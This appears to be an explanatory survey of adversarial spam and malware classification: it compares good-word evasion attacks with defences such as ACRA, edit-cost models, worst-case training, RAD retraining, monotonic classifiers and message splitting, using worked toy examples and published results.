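On Enron-Spam and Ling-Spam, two-word attacks got every spam message past naive Bayes. Its accuracy of 0.800 on Ling-Spam comes entirely from the legitimate mail, so accuracy can be misleading when spam is a small share of the total. ACRA caught 94% of the same spam and blocked no more legitimate mail than naive Bayes did. On Spambase, allowing a second word barely changed ACRA's accuracy, which was 0.905 under one-word attacks with the same sample size.

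The Enron-Spam result is less encouraging. ACRA did much better than a filter that caught nothing, but it still let through three in ten spam messages and blocked 13% of legitimate mail, a loss few people would accept.

### When the defender has the wrong picture of the spammer

In these experiments, the attacking spammer's gains, costs and appetite for risk were exactly the averages of the ranges the defender had assumed in her simulations. The results show that the method works when her assumptions hold, but a real spammer has no reason to match them.

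Naveiro and colleagues therefore also tested spammers whose estimate p differed from the defender's guess. They compared ACRA with a game-theoretic version of the filter, in which the defender treats her guess about p as certain. When the guess was nearly right, the two did about equally well if ACRA's spread factor was low. When the guess was further off, the game-theoretic version lost accuracy, while ACRA remained mostly as accurate as before.

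The first test drew the spammer's errors from the same family of distributions that ACRA assumes, which could have favoured ACRA, so a second test drew them evenly from a fixed interval. ACRA's accuracy stayed above 0.89 in every setting of the first test and above 0.87 in every setting of the second.

Allowing for too much uncertainty can also make the classifier less accurate, so the defender can't simply choose the widest range to be safe. In the main experiment, both kinds of error became more frequent as the spread factor rose, because a defender who considers almost any behaviour possible learns little from her simulations. In the comparison with the game-theoretic version, ACRA did worse when it allowed for much more uncertainty than there was.

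All of these spammers kept to the edit limit. The spread factor widens the defender's beliefs about what the spammer thinks, but no value of it makes the sum include an original message outside the assumed origin set.

### Drawing likely originals instead of listing them

ACRA needs P(x | spam), the frequency of each possible original among spam messages. Naive Bayes provides this, but many classifiers, including most neural networks, only estimate how likely a given message is to be spam. Naveiro and colleagues listed support for such classifiers as a possible extension of their method. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks. A Bayesian Approach* (2020) instead samples likely originals and runs the classifier on them.

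The defender samples using approximate Bayesian computation, which is useful when a process is easy to simulate but its probabilities are hard to calculate. She draws a candidate original from the kind of data she expects to receive and runs it through the simulated attacker. She keeps the candidate only if the result is close enough to the message she received. After many draws, the candidates she has kept are approximately a sample from the originals that could explain the message, and she averages the classifier's answers over them.

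In the toy filter, suppose half the mail is spam and spammers always add two good words. About one draw in eight then ends up as exactly "free", "meeting" and "attached". Of those draws, 95% began as spam, which matches the sum in the table. The defender gets this figure without listing the origin set or calculating any weights.

### Why the work moved to training

The weakness of this kind of sampling is that it rejects most simulated messages. Suppose a simulated message has a 90% chance of agreeing with the received one on each feature, independently. With the 54 words of Spambase, about one draw in 300 matches on every feature. With 1,000 features, one in 6 × 10⁴⁵ does. The defender can accept looser matches, but the originals she keeps become less relevant to the received message. She also has to start again for each new message, since the candidates that explain one message don't help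 explain the next.

*Protecting Classifiers from Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the same work, therefore keeps the sampling method as an initial procedure for a classifier in operation. For large-scale problems, it uses a second method that simulates attacks during training, so the defender runs the simulations once, before any mail arrives.

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, put both methods into one framework and explain how they differ. A reactive defence, such as ACRA, assumes that the label belongs to the unseen original, infers what that original was, and classifies it. In a proactive defence, the defender considers the versions of each training example that an attacker might produce and trains the model to label them correctly. The model then classifies each incoming message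 as it stands.

The proactive defence drops two of ACRA's requirements. The defender doesn't need to know how common each original message is, because she never has to guess what the original was. She also doesn't need the probability that an attacker would turn one given message into another, as long as she can simulate him. Many realistic attacks search for a good edit step by step, and for these there is no formula for that probability.

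The two defences solve slightly different problems, though, and Arce and colleagues prove that they lead to different predictions. Their tests also show that moving the work to training can sacrifice some protection. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images, and limited the total size of the attacker's changes to an image's pixel values. The attacker could change any number of pixels, so this was not an edit limit in the sense of k-GWI. The strongest attack on the undefended model took 50 steps to find its changes.

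For the reactive defence, Arce and colleagues treated the training images as the possible originals and weighted each by the probability that an attacker would turn it into the image received. One version sets its model of the digits in advance, and the other adjusts the model to each new image. For comparison, they included ordinary adversarial training, in which a simulated attacker makes one fixed attack on each training example.

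| Defence | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under the 50-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| Reactive, fixed model | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Reactive, adjusted to each image | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Proactive, one-step attacks with random noise, half of the images clean | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Proactive, several kinds of attack | 0.97 | 0.70 |

The reactive defences held up best against this attack, but they misclassified more than one in ten clean images and need the whole training set in memory to classify anything. The proactive defences were less protective but kept their accuracy on clean images, so they are probably the better choice for a filter that handles mostly legitimate mail.

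Ordinary adversarial training did surprisingly badly. Arce and colleagues trained it and the version with random noise on the same mix of half clean and half attacked images, so the comparison supports their view that uncertainty about the attacker is worth modelling. But both versions trained on single-step attacks, and ordinary training with a multi-step attacker might have closed some of the gap.

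Arce and colleagues also trained a model only on attacked images, which another neural network had learned to produce. Its accuracy on clean images was 0.59, compared with 0.96 when half of the training images were clean. The toy filter failed in the same way when the defender assumed that every spammer pads his message. In both cases, the fix was to allow for unaltered inputs.

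## Charging the attacker for each extra edit

Real spammers have no fixed edit limit, but each word they add makes the message a little stranger to read and a little less likely to sell anything, so at some point another word isn't worth adding. A limit of three edits misses this because it treats a third added word as harmless to the spammer and a fourth as impossible. A defender can model the effect by subtracting a penalty from the attacker's gain for every edit and assuming that the attacker stops when another edit would gain less than the penalty. Naveiro and colleagues did this in ACRA, on top of their fixed limit of one or two words.

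### From a price to a limit

Let G be the difference between what a delivered message and a blocked one are worth to the spammer. Let b be the price of one edit, and $p_m$ the chance that the filter blocks the message after m edits. The edits are worth $G(p_0 - p_m)$ to him on average and cost him bm, so an attack pays only if

$$G\,(p_0 - p_m) > b\,m$$

The chance of a block can fall by at most 1, so charging for each edit keeps m below G/b.

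In ACRA's experiments, the spammer gains 5 if his message gets through, loses 5 if the filter catches it, and loses 0.5 for each word in the attack. G is therefore 10, so the implied limit is 20 words. A 20-word attack that turned certain failure into certain success would only break even, and any longer attack would leave him worse off than sending the message unchanged. A risk-neutral spammer, who cares only about his average payoff, gains from one more word only if it lowers the chance of a block by more than 0.5/10 = 0.05.

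Suppose the spammer facing the toy filter treats the filter's spam probability as the chance that his message will be blocked. For a message containing "free", that chance is 0.98 with no good words, 0.74 with one, 0.13 with two and 0.01 with three. The table keeps G at 10 and varies the charge for each edit.

| Price per word | Implied limit | Most profitable number of words |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 3 |
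| 1.5 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 |

The implied limit is an upper bound, and the spammer often stops well short of it. At a price of 3 per word, adding just the first word isn't worthwhile, because it lowers the chance of a block by 0.24, which is worth 2.4 to him. Adding two words is worth 8.5 and costs 6. A defender who simulates the spammer therefore has to compare whole attacks. If she assumes he adds one word at a time and stops at the first one worth less than its price, she will wrongly conclude that he never attacks.

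In ACRA's own experiments, the charge for each edit did little to restrain the spammer. He could add at most two words, so he was charged at most 1 for a chance to gain 10, and nearly all the restraint came from the fixed limit.

### A spammer who likes to gamble

ACRA's spammer is risk-seeking, with utility $e^{0.5(Y - B)}$, where Y is his gain or loss from the filter's verdict and B is the cost of his edits. The cost of each added word multiplies his utility by $e^{-0.25}$, or about 0.78, whatever the verdict. Another word is therefore worth adding only if it raises his expected utility by more than 28% before that cost is counted.

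That is easy when he is almost sure to fail, because his expected utility is then close to zero and a small improvement is a large percentage increase, but it is hard when he is already likely to succeed.

| Current chance of a block | Drop needed if risk-neutral | Drop needed with ACRA's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.008 |
| 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 0.22 | 0.05 | no drop is enough |

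The implied limit of 20 doesn't change, since even a gambler wouldn't accept a total charge of more than 10 to turn a loss of 5 into a gain of 5. But the attacker can choose much shorter attacks. If an unaltered message has an even chance of getting through, a risk-neutral spammer might add up to nine words and ACRA's spammer at most two. In the toy filter, at 0.5 per word, ACRA's spammer stops after two good words, while the risk-neutral one adds the third.

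### Cutting off the sum

A fixed limit removes from the defender's sum every original more than k words away, but a penalty for each extra edit leaves most of them in. With 54 words in the filter, a penalty that implies a limit of 20 still allows 6.8 × 10¹⁴ possible messages, compared with 26,290 under a fixed limit of three. Naveiro and colleagues mention restricting insertions either explicitly, through a limit, or implicitly, through a penalty on additional words. The penalty saves computation only if the defender can ignore the long attacks it makes improbable.

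If she believes that at most a share ε of spammers add more than k words, she can leave out every original more than k words away from the message she received and keep the other weights as they are. Over all the messages she might receive, the missing terms add up to at most a share ε of spam. She will deliver some messages, both spam and legitimate, that the full sum would have blocked, but the net harm is no greater than that of delivering an extra share ε of the spam.

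For example, suppose half of all spammers add no words, half of the rest add one, half of the remainder add two, and so on. A defender who considers at most six added words then leaves out fewer than 1% of spammers. For a message that contains 40 of the filter's words, this limit reduces the number of possible originals from 1.1 × 10¹² to 4.6 million, which is still a lot of work for one email.

Giving distant originals less weight works only if the weights fall quickly, because the number of possible originals rises with distance. Gallego and colleagues suggest weighting each possible original by the inverse of its distance from the received message, on the grounds that changes take the attacker some effort. Suppose the message contains 10 good words and the attacker only inserts good words. There are 10 possible originals one word away and 252 five words away, so the second group gets about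 five times the total weight of the first. Ignoring originals more than three words away would discard 69% of the weight. Gallego and colleagues also offer a plain distance limit, but they expect better forecasts from modeling the attacker's decision explicitly than from either rule.

### When a price and a limit select the same attacks

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, work out when the two assumptions coincide. They study problems such as fraud detection, which use tables rather than text. Their attacker can test an altered example before using it, and he uses it only if his gain minus his costs exceeds some margin. If every altered version of an example would earn him the same amount, this rule is equivalent to a spending limit of the gain minus the margin. If every edit also costs the same, the spending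 limit is a limit on the number of edits.

But that limit differs from one example to the next. A fraudulent transaction of $2,000 is worth more effort to an attacker than one of $200, so a single k allows either too many edits for the smaller or too few for the larger. In their experiments, defences that treated every example as equally valuable could make a classifier less robust against attackers who concentrated on the profitable ones. Defences designed for profit-seeking attackers held up well against both those attackers and ones who valued every example equally.

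The penalty can also vary between edits, whereas a plain count treats them all alike. For the toy spammer, adding "thanks" barely affects the message and deleting "free" removes the offer, yet each is one edit. Replacing a word with a synonym changes two binary features, turning one off and the other on, but hardly harms the message. *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) therefore proposes a cost function that accounts for such substitutions.

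The attacker's goal matters even when the charges are equal. Biggio and colleagues let the spammer use his whole allowance of edits to lower the message's spam score. Li and Vorobeychik describe two other attackers. One looks for the message that gets past the filter at the lowest total charge, and sends his original if that charge exceeds his budget. The other weighs the charge against how harmless the message looks, and may keep editing after the filter would already deliver it.

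In the toy filter, suppose each added word costs 1 and the budget is 3. The first of these attackers adds two good words and stops. The second also adds the third, because it lowers the log odds of spam by 2.9 and costs only 1. A defender who expects one of these attackers may not recognize the other's messages.

### The cheapest disguise

ACRA grew out of *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), which treats spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an attacker who both have costs. The spammer earns 20 for each message that gets through and nothing for one that doesn't. Dalvi and colleagues gave him three kinds of attack:

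- He adds words at a price of 1 each, so he can afford 20.
- He adds words at a price of 0.1 per character, so he can afford 200 characters.
- He replaces words with synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, at a price of 1 each.

Before attacking, the spammer works out the lowest-cost set of edits that would bring his message's score down to the threshold. He knows how much each possible edit lowers the score. If every word costs the same, he starts by adding the good words that lower it most. If the costs differ, finding the best set is a form of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, and simple shortcuts can fail.

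Suppose the gap is 6 and the price is 0.1 per letter.

| Word | Lowers the score by | Price |
|---|---|---|
| "attached" | 5 | 0.8 |
| "thanks" | 3 | 0.6 |
| "memo" | 3 | 0.4 |

A spammer who starts with the strongest word picks "attached" and then also needs "memo", for a total charge of 1.2. If he starts with the word that has the most effect per unit of charge, he picks "memo" and then "attached", which is the same pair. The disguise with the lowest total charge is "thanks" and "memo", at 1.0.

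Dalvi and colleagues find the cheapest disguise with dynamic programming. They round the scores to whole units and fill in a table with the lowest cost of reducing the score by each number of units, using only the first word, then the first two words, and so on. They compute each entry by comparing earlier entries with and without the new word. The work grows with the size of the gap times the number of possible edits, rather than with the number of combinations. The spammer uses the cheapest disguise if it costs less than 20 and otherwise sends the message unchanged.

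The classifier uses this reasoning to infer which words a spammer added. A spammer who is penalized for each added word adds only those he needs, so the classifier treats a word as possibly added only if removing it would make naive Bayes block the message. This leaves few possible original messages to consider, and the classifier took less than 5 milliseconds per email on average.

The main results are for Ling-Spam, which has 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages. In these results, blocking a legitimate message counted ten times as heavily against the defender as delivering a spam message.

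| Attack | Spam missed by naive Bayes | Spam missed by the adversary-aware classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not reported |
| Added words, priced per word | 481 | 93 |
| Added words, priced per character | 477 | 94 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 |

When the attacker added words, the new classifier missed about as much spam as naive Bayes did with no attacker. It recovered less of the loss when the attacker substituted synonyms. Neither classifier blocked more than two legitimate messages in any of these tests.

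These results are excellent, but the spammer in the experiments did exactly what the classifier was designed to anticipate. Dalvi and colleagues assume that each side knows the other's costs, and that the spammer knows the filter's word weights and believes he is facing plain naive Bayes. With the toy filter, he can get past the defence by adding one more good word than he needs. If he adds two good words to "free", both are suspects, because the filter would block the message if either were removed. If he adds all three, the filter would still deliver the message if any one were removed, so none is a suspect. The classifier then treats the message as unedited and delivers it. The third word raises his spending from 2 to 3, out of his 20.

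Dalvi and colleagues also let the spammer and the classifier respond to each other over many rounds. Their classifier always did better than naive Bayes, but the game never stabilized in the version where spammers add words. Once spammers used a good word heavily, it no longer indicated legitimate email, so they dropped it. The word then disappeared from spam and became a good word again.

### Finding a cheap disguise by trial and error

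A spammer can find a way past a filter with few edits without knowing its word weights. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) give him only one blocked spam message, one delivered legitimate message, and the ability to send test messages and see which ones are blocked. Each word he adds or removes counts as one change, and he wants to get his spam through with as few changes as possible.

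The attacker starts from a legitimate message, which he treats as a heavily edited version of his spam. He undoes any change he can undo without the filter blocking the result. Then he tries to replace two of the remaining changes with a single different one. He repeats both steps until neither works.

Lowd and Meek prove that against a linear filter with binary features, the spammer's final version has at most twice as many changes as necessary. If a disguise existed with fewer than half as many changes, its most effective change would do more than the two weakest changes in the spammer's version combined. He could then have replaced those two with that one, so his search wouldn't have stopped. He doesn't have to learn how the whole filter works, and the number of tests he needs grows only polynomially with the number of features. By contrast, even deciding whether a given word can ever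 affect the verdict is NP-complete.

They tested this on naive Bayes and on a maximum entropy model, another linear classifier, both trained on the Hotmail messages. The median number of words the spammer changed to disguise a message ranged from 10 to 34, depending on the filter and his word list. In at least half of the successful runs, he changed at most 17% more words than the minimum needed, and he never exceeded the minimum by more than 50%.

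With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median search against naive Bayes needed 261,000 test messages, and the longest needed almost 6.5 million. With only the 1,000 most common words, the median fell to 25,000, and the disguises were still about as close to the fewest edits possible. In 16% of the runs against naive Bayes and 28% against the other filter, the spammer never found a word that changed the verdict. Lowd and Meek left these runs out of the figures above.

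Their cost function counts changed words but not test messages. A quarter of a million tests would be absurd for someone sending one email, but a spammer who can reuse the words in millions of emails may find the effort per message negligible, provided the filter doesn't change in the meantime.

### Guessing the price

All of these models need a cost for each edit, and the defender can only guess it. Dalvi and colleagues concede that neither side is likely to know the other's costs, although they think a rough guess is plausible. More seriously, software can make the cost of adding a word almost zero. A program can insert a hidden paragraph, like the ones Cisco Talos found in email, as easily as a single word, and without weakening the message the reader sees. At a cost of 0.01 per word, ACRA's figures imply a limit of 1,000 words.

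Kireev and colleagues reply that the defender needs only a lower bound on the price, because a classifier that withstands every attack affordable at that price also withstands attackers with higher costs. This holds for worst-case defences, but a lower bound close to zero barely limits the number of edits. The argument also doesn't apply to ACRA, where a defender who assumes too low a price expects nearly every spammer to edit his message. She may then deliver unedited spam, as the toy filter did when she assumed that all spammers add two words.

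ACRA treats the price as uncertain. In their main experiment, Naveiro and colleagues drew the price of a word evenly from the range 0.4 to 0.6, which implies a limit of between 16 and 25 words. This narrow range assumes that the defender knows the price fairly well. A defender who knows less might draw it from the range 0 to 1. The average price is still 0.5, but for about one simulated spammer in ten, the price is now below 0.1, so an attack of more than 100 words could be worthwhile. Most of these spammers would get through with far fewer words, but the defender can no longer rule out long attacks from the price alone. Naveiro and colleagues tested what happens when the defender misjudges the spammer's estimate of his chances, but not when she misjudges the price.

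## Training against k edits, or against any number of insertions

ACRA depends on guesses about the spammer's gains, costs and beliefs, any of which may be wrong. The defender can avoid most of the guessing by assuming that the spammer always makes the most damaging edits the limit allows, and training the filter that does best against them. This is called worst-case or minimax training, because it minimizes the maximum loss. Alternatively, she can restrict the filter so that adding words never helps the spammer, however many he adds.

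### The worst k words for a linear filter

Training a linear filter means choosing word weights that keep the total loss on the training messages low. Suppose the filter blocks any message with a positive score. A common measure of loss is the hinge loss, which is zero for a spam message that scores at least 1 and rises by one for every point below that. A legitimate message has to score −1 or less to incur no loss. In worst-case training, the defender counts each spam message's loss after the best possible attack on it:

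$$\min_{f} \; \sum_{\text{legit } x} \ell(f(x)) \; + \sum_{\text{spam } x} \; \max_{x' \in A_k(x)} \ell(f(x'))$$

Here f is the filter's score, ℓ is the loss given the message's true label, and $A_k(x)$ is the attack set of x under the limit k.

With 54 words and k = 3, an attack set can have 26,290 members, and the defender must find the worst one for every spam message each time she adjusts the weights. If the filter is linear, she can find it by sorting the words by weight, as Biggio and colleagues' simulated spammer does. The worst insertions are the k absent words with the most negative weights, or all the absent words with negative weights if there are fewer than k.

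Suppose a spam message scores 3, and the good words it lacks have weights of −2, −1.5 and −1.

| Edit limit k | Weights of the added words | Worst score | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −2, −1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | −2, −1.5, −1 | −1.5 | 2.5 |

The filter still blocks the message when k = 1 but delivers it when k = 2. In ordinary training this message adds nothing to the loss, so the defender has no reason to change the weights. In training with k = 2 it adds 1.5, which she can reduce by spreading the evidence for legitimate mail over more words. Six words weighted −0.75 each have the same total as the original three, so a legitimate message that contains all six gets as much credit as before. But the spammer's best two words now lower his score only from 3 to 1.5, and he needs four to get through.

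### Up to K missing features

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, worked out this kind of training for deletions. They wanted classifiers that keep working when features disappear, as when pixels in a camera fail or when a word such as "hurricane" drops out of spam. Up to K features of each example may be set to zero, and the classifier has to do as well as possible when the worst K go missing:

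$$\min_w \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C \sum_i \big[\, 1 - y_i\, w \cdot x_i + s_i \,\big]_+$$

The label $y_i$ is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, and the brackets with the plus sign turn negative values into zero. The first term discourages large weights, and C sets how much errors matter relative to that term. Without $s_i$, this is an ordinary support vector machine. $s_i$ is the damage from the worst K deletions, which is the sum of the K largest contributions that features make to the correct answer for that example.

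The formula has a maximum (the worst deletions) inside a minimum (the best weights), which standard solvers can't handle directly. Globerson and Roweis replaced the maximum with an equivalent minimum. If the contributions are $c_1, \dots, c_d$, then

$$s = \min_{z,\,v} \; Kz + \sum_j v_j \quad \text{where } v_j \ge 0 \text{ and } z + v_j \ge c_j$$

The number z is a cutoff, and each $v_j$ is the amount by which a contribution exceeds it. Suppose the contributions are 2, 1.5 and 1, and K = 2. A cutoff of 1.5 gives 2 × 1.5 + 0.5 = 3.5, which is the sum of the two largest contributions and the lowest value any cutoff can give. A cutoff of 2 gives 4, and a cutoff of 0 gives 4.5. Both levels of the problem are now minimizations, so the solver can choose the weights and the cutoffs together. The result is a quadratic program that computers can solve in polynomial time.

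The size of this program grows with the number of training examples times the number of features, but not with K, so 1,000 emails with 1,000 features require about a million variables, compared with about 2,000 for an ordinary support vector machine. In 2006, Globerson and Roweis considered a problem with a million variables roughly the largest that was feasible.

The same program can defend against added good words if each feature records that a word is absent, because adding the word then deletes the feature. The defender would apply the worst case only to spam, whereas Globerson and Roweis apply it to both classes.

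Globerson and Roweis also considered a weaker opponent, who has to delete the same K features from every example. This problem is harder to solve, even though the opponent is weaker, because the worst deletions can no longer be found separately for each message. They found no method more efficient than trying every set of K features. With 57 features and K = 10, there are about 43 billion sets.

They tested the original version on Spambase and on 5,000 emails from one author's mailbox, training on only 50 emails each time. On Spambase it made fewer errors than a support vector machine even when no words were missing, perhaps because the latter overfitted such a small sample. On the personal mail it did better with up to 20 of the 185 words deleted. Beyond that, both methods did no better than labelling every message legitimate. On handwritten digits, its error rate rose more slowly than the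 support vector machine's as up to 150 of the 784 pixels were deleted.

These tests were easier than a spammer's attack because the deletions were random, and random deletions do much less harm than chosen ones. The best K was therefore well below the number of features removed. For telling 4s from 7s with 50 pixels missing, it was about 25. Globerson and Roweis chose K on held-out examples with the same number of deletions as the test examples, which a defender who has never seen the attack can't do. *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features* later approximated a similar problem with linear programming and proved bounds on the resulting classifier's errors on new data.

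### Retraining on simulated attacks

The quadratic program works only for linear classifiers. In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014), Li and Vorobeychik allowed for more varied attackers, who have limits on edits and test messages and may swap words for synonyms. They wrote one large optimization problem in which the defender chooses linear weights and each attacker responds. To make it manageable, they grouped the spam into 100 clusters and added possible attacks only when they affected the solution. The resulting filters made fewer errors under attack than ordinary classifiers and two earlier game-theoretic methods on all three datasets.

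As the attacker's budget for test messages grew, the best filters gave weight to more words, as with the six small weights in the example above. Designers usually discard weak features to keep a filter from overfitting. But Li and Vorobeychik found that the best number of features was higher under attack than on clean data, because a filter with few features leaves the spammer more unmonitored words to switch to.

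This method could handle only about 10 to 30 features. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, therefore proposed an approximation called RAD, short for "retraining with adversarial examples", which works with any classifier:

1. Train the classifier.
2. For each malicious training example, find the attacker's best altered version against the current classifier.
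3. Add every altered version that is not already in the training data, labelled malicious.
4. Repeat until a round produces nothing new.

Binary features allow only finitely many messages, so the loop must end. In practice it took 5 to 20 rounds. Developers of language models use a related form of adversarial training, with short adversarial suffixes instead of altered emails.

RAD guarantees that the final classifier's training loss is at least as large as the loss the simulated attacker would cause, so the defender can limit the damage by keeping the training loss low. This is because, when the loop stops, the training data already includes the best attack on each malicious example, along with the original examples and earlier attacks. The proof no longer holds if the defender deletes old attacks or gives them less weight to restore the balance of spam and legitimate mail.

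The guarantee holds only for the training messages, and only if step 2 finds the best attack, which is hard for most classifiers. RAD uses a simple search that repeatedly picks a feature at random and changes it if that helps the attacker, stopping when the improvements become negligible. It runs the search from several random starting points and keeps the best result. Li and colleagues found that a few restarts were usually enough to find the best attack.

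The simulated attacker has no fixed limit on edits. He minimizes the filter's score plus a penalty for his edits, and keeps his original if the filter would block the altered version anyway. With binary features, the penalty for m edits in the main experiments is $e^{\lambda\sqrt{m+1}}$, where a larger λ means a larger penalty. With λ = 1, the first edit adds about 1.4 to the penalty, the third 1.7 and the tenth 4. A spammer with many good words that each lower the log odds of spam by 2.9, as those in the toy filter do, would stop after adding seven.

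Li and colleagues tested RAD on the Enron emails. With 30 binary features, it did nearly as well as solving the large optimization problem and ran much faster. With 2,000, it made naive Bayes, logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network substantially more robust. Retraining hardly affected accuracy when there was no attacker, and sometimes improved it, though the detailed comparison used handwritten digits rather than emails. RAD also remained effective when the attacker's cost formula differed from the one the defender had assumed.

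The simulated attacker may be stronger than most real ones. Li and colleagues used data from an experiment in which people tried to get 10 spam and phishing emails past a filter. They did much worse than the automated attacks. When RAD trained on a statistical model of how these people behaved, the filter caught more of their actual submissions. Ten emails is a small test, though, and professional spammers have more practice than the volunteers.

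A simulated attacker can also make edits that a real one couldn't. In *Hardening Classifiers against Evasion*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) studied detectors of malicious PDF files. Their attacker was EvadeML, a program that deletes, inserts and swaps parts of real files and checks that the result still behaves maliciously. After ten rounds of retraining on EvadeML's files, the detectors withstood it. Two of the detectors use binary features, which record whether a file contains a particular structure. When Tong and colleagues instead retrained these two on simulated attacks that changed the features directly, as RAD does, the detectors were still inadequately protected against EvadeML.

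Real attacks left some features intact, presumably because the malicious code needs them. Forbidding the simulated attacker to change those features closed most of the gap. Detectors trained this way also withstood a different attack program, MalGAN, which evaded the detectors retrained on EvadeML's files. The equivalent in a spam filter is to stop the simulated spammer from deleting the sales pitch. If he can drop "free" as easily as he adds "meeting", the defender trains against spam that contains no offer, and her filter gives too little weight to the best evidence of spam.

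### Making added words useless

Worst-case training and RAD still require a limit or a penalty on the attacker's edits. A defender facing only insertions needs neither if they use a monotonic classifier, in which no feature can lower the malicious score.

Padding can't defeat such a classifier, because adding a word switches a feature from 0 to 1, which never lowers the score. If the filter blocks the original, the message's score is already above the threshold and stays there however many words the spammer adds. A linear filter is monotonic if none of its weights is negative. A neural network is monotonic if its connection weights are non-negative and each unit's output never falls as its input rises.

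Against a spammer who can add any number of words, the defender loses nothing by restricting herself to monotonic filters. She can replace any filter with a monotonic one that blocks a message only if the original blocks both that message and every version of it with words added. A spammer can get a message past the new filter exactly when he could have padded it past the original, and the new filter never blocks a legitimate message that the original delivers. This assumes that every spammer pads as well as he can. The original filter may catch more unedited spam.

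Giving up the evidence of good words reduces accuracy. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, measured the loss on more than a million programs. At a false positive rate of 1%, their monotonic classifier detected 62% of malware. They reported a drop of about 13% from a regular classifier, which would have detected about 71% if they meant 13 percent, or 75% if they meant 13 percentage points. The regular classifier could also use features that the monotonic one could not, so the drop includes the effect of restricting the features.

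Incer and colleagues call this the cost of security. They describe their classifier as one "that cannot be evaded", but that is true only of attackers who only add features. Microsoft, which credits them with the idea, notes that an attacker can still evade a monotonic model by removing malicious features.

*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018) applies a monotonic classifier to the log of a program's actions as it runs. New log entries can raise the estimated probability that the program is malicious but never lower it, so an attacker can't avoid detection by adding harmless actions, and a warning never has to be withdrawn as the log grows. Monotonic classifiers suit email less well in one respect, because email filters get much of their accuracy from words that suggest a message is legitimate, which a monotonic filter has to ignore.

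A defender can try to recover some of the lost accuracy by loosening the restriction. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) starts with a fully monotonic neural network and then relaxes the constraint on its weights. But once some features can lower the score, the proof no longer applies, and the number of insertions matters again.

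The 2014 paper by Li and Vorobeychik applies a similar idea to substitutions. If a spammer can replace "money" with "cash", the defender groups the two words into a single feature, which is on if either is present. Any number of swaps within a group then leaves the score unchanged, but the groups protect only against swaps the defender has anticipated. Filters built this way often beat the two earlier game-theoretic methods on the Enron emails but did relatively poorly on Ling-Spam.

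### Splitting the message

A defender can also keep good words from offsetting the sales pitch by scoring parts of a message separately. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, divided each email into parts and classified it as spam if at least one part was spam. In the toy filter, a message with "free" in its first half and three good words in its second has a spam probability of 0.01 when scored as a whole. The first half alone has a probability of 0.98, so a filter that scores the halves separately blocks the message.

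Splitting an email in half works because spammers usually put their good words at the beginning or end, where they don't interrupt the pitch. A spammer who knows about the split can get around it by putting good words at both ends, or by appending many of them. If he appends 300 good words to a 100-word pitch, the first half of the email contains the whole pitch and 100 good words.

Jorgensen and colleagues therefore tried three other ways of dividing an email that ignore word order. The simplest sorts the words into a group typical of spam, a neutral group and a group typical of legitimate mail. It scores each word by dividing its frequency in spam by the sum of its frequencies in spam and legitimate mail. In the toy filter, "free" scores 0.89 and "meeting" scores 0.09. All the good words go into the legitimate group, so adding more of them doesn't change the spam group. The other two methods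 compare the whole message with an average spam message and an average legitimate one, and derive one part from each comparison.

If the filter labeled a message as spam whenever one part was spam, this sorting would give almost the same protection as a monotonic classifier, since nothing in the legitimate group could offset the spam group. Jorgensen and colleagues instead used a version of logistic regression that combines the parts' probabilities more smoothly, so the protection is less absolute. They report that, when messages were split in a suitable way, it withstood good word attacks better than ordinary logistic regression and other common spam filters.

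They also describe an earlier test of simple retraining, in which Webb and colleagues (2005) mixed spam with passages from legitimate mail. The accuracy of four filters fell from as much as 98% to between 50% and 75%. The filters improved when they were trained on an equal mix of normal and camouflaged messages. But retraining once prepares a filter only for the camouflage in the training data. The attacker can change methods in response, so RAD retrains repeatedly.

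Splitting a legitimate message makes the filter more likely to block it, because each part is another chance to look like spam. The plain toy filter delivers a message that contains "free", "meeting" and "attached". If "free" is alone in the first half, a filter that judges the halves separately blocks the message. Training on split messages can reduce this problem, but the filter still judges each part without some of the evidence that the message is legitimate.

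### Limiting the number of edits or the kind

The toy filter is small enough that we can work out the best rule under each assumption. If spam and legitimate mail are equally common and both kinds of error count equally, the best filter against one added good word blocks every message containing "free" unless it also contains all three good words. The best filter against unlimited additions blocks every message containing "free". The table shows how much spam each filter catches when every spammer makes the same attack wherever possible.

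| Attack | Plain naive Bayes | Best filter for k = 1 | Monotonic filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 80% | 80% |
| One good word added | 69% | 79% | 80% |
| Two good words added | 0% | 69% | 80% |
| Three good words added | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| "free" disguised as "f-r-e-e" | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| Share of legitimate mail blocked | 16% | 9% | 10% |

The filter for k = 1 can still use good words as evidence, and it blocks slightly less legitimate mail than the monotonic filter. For k = 2 or more, the monotonic filter is best, because the vocabulary is so small that the spammer can add enough good words to make them useless as evidence. The Bayesian defender who assumed that half of all spammers add two words arrived at the same rule. In a filter with thousands of words, a limit of two would leave the defender much more evidence, so assuming a small k can preserve more accuracy than it does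 here.

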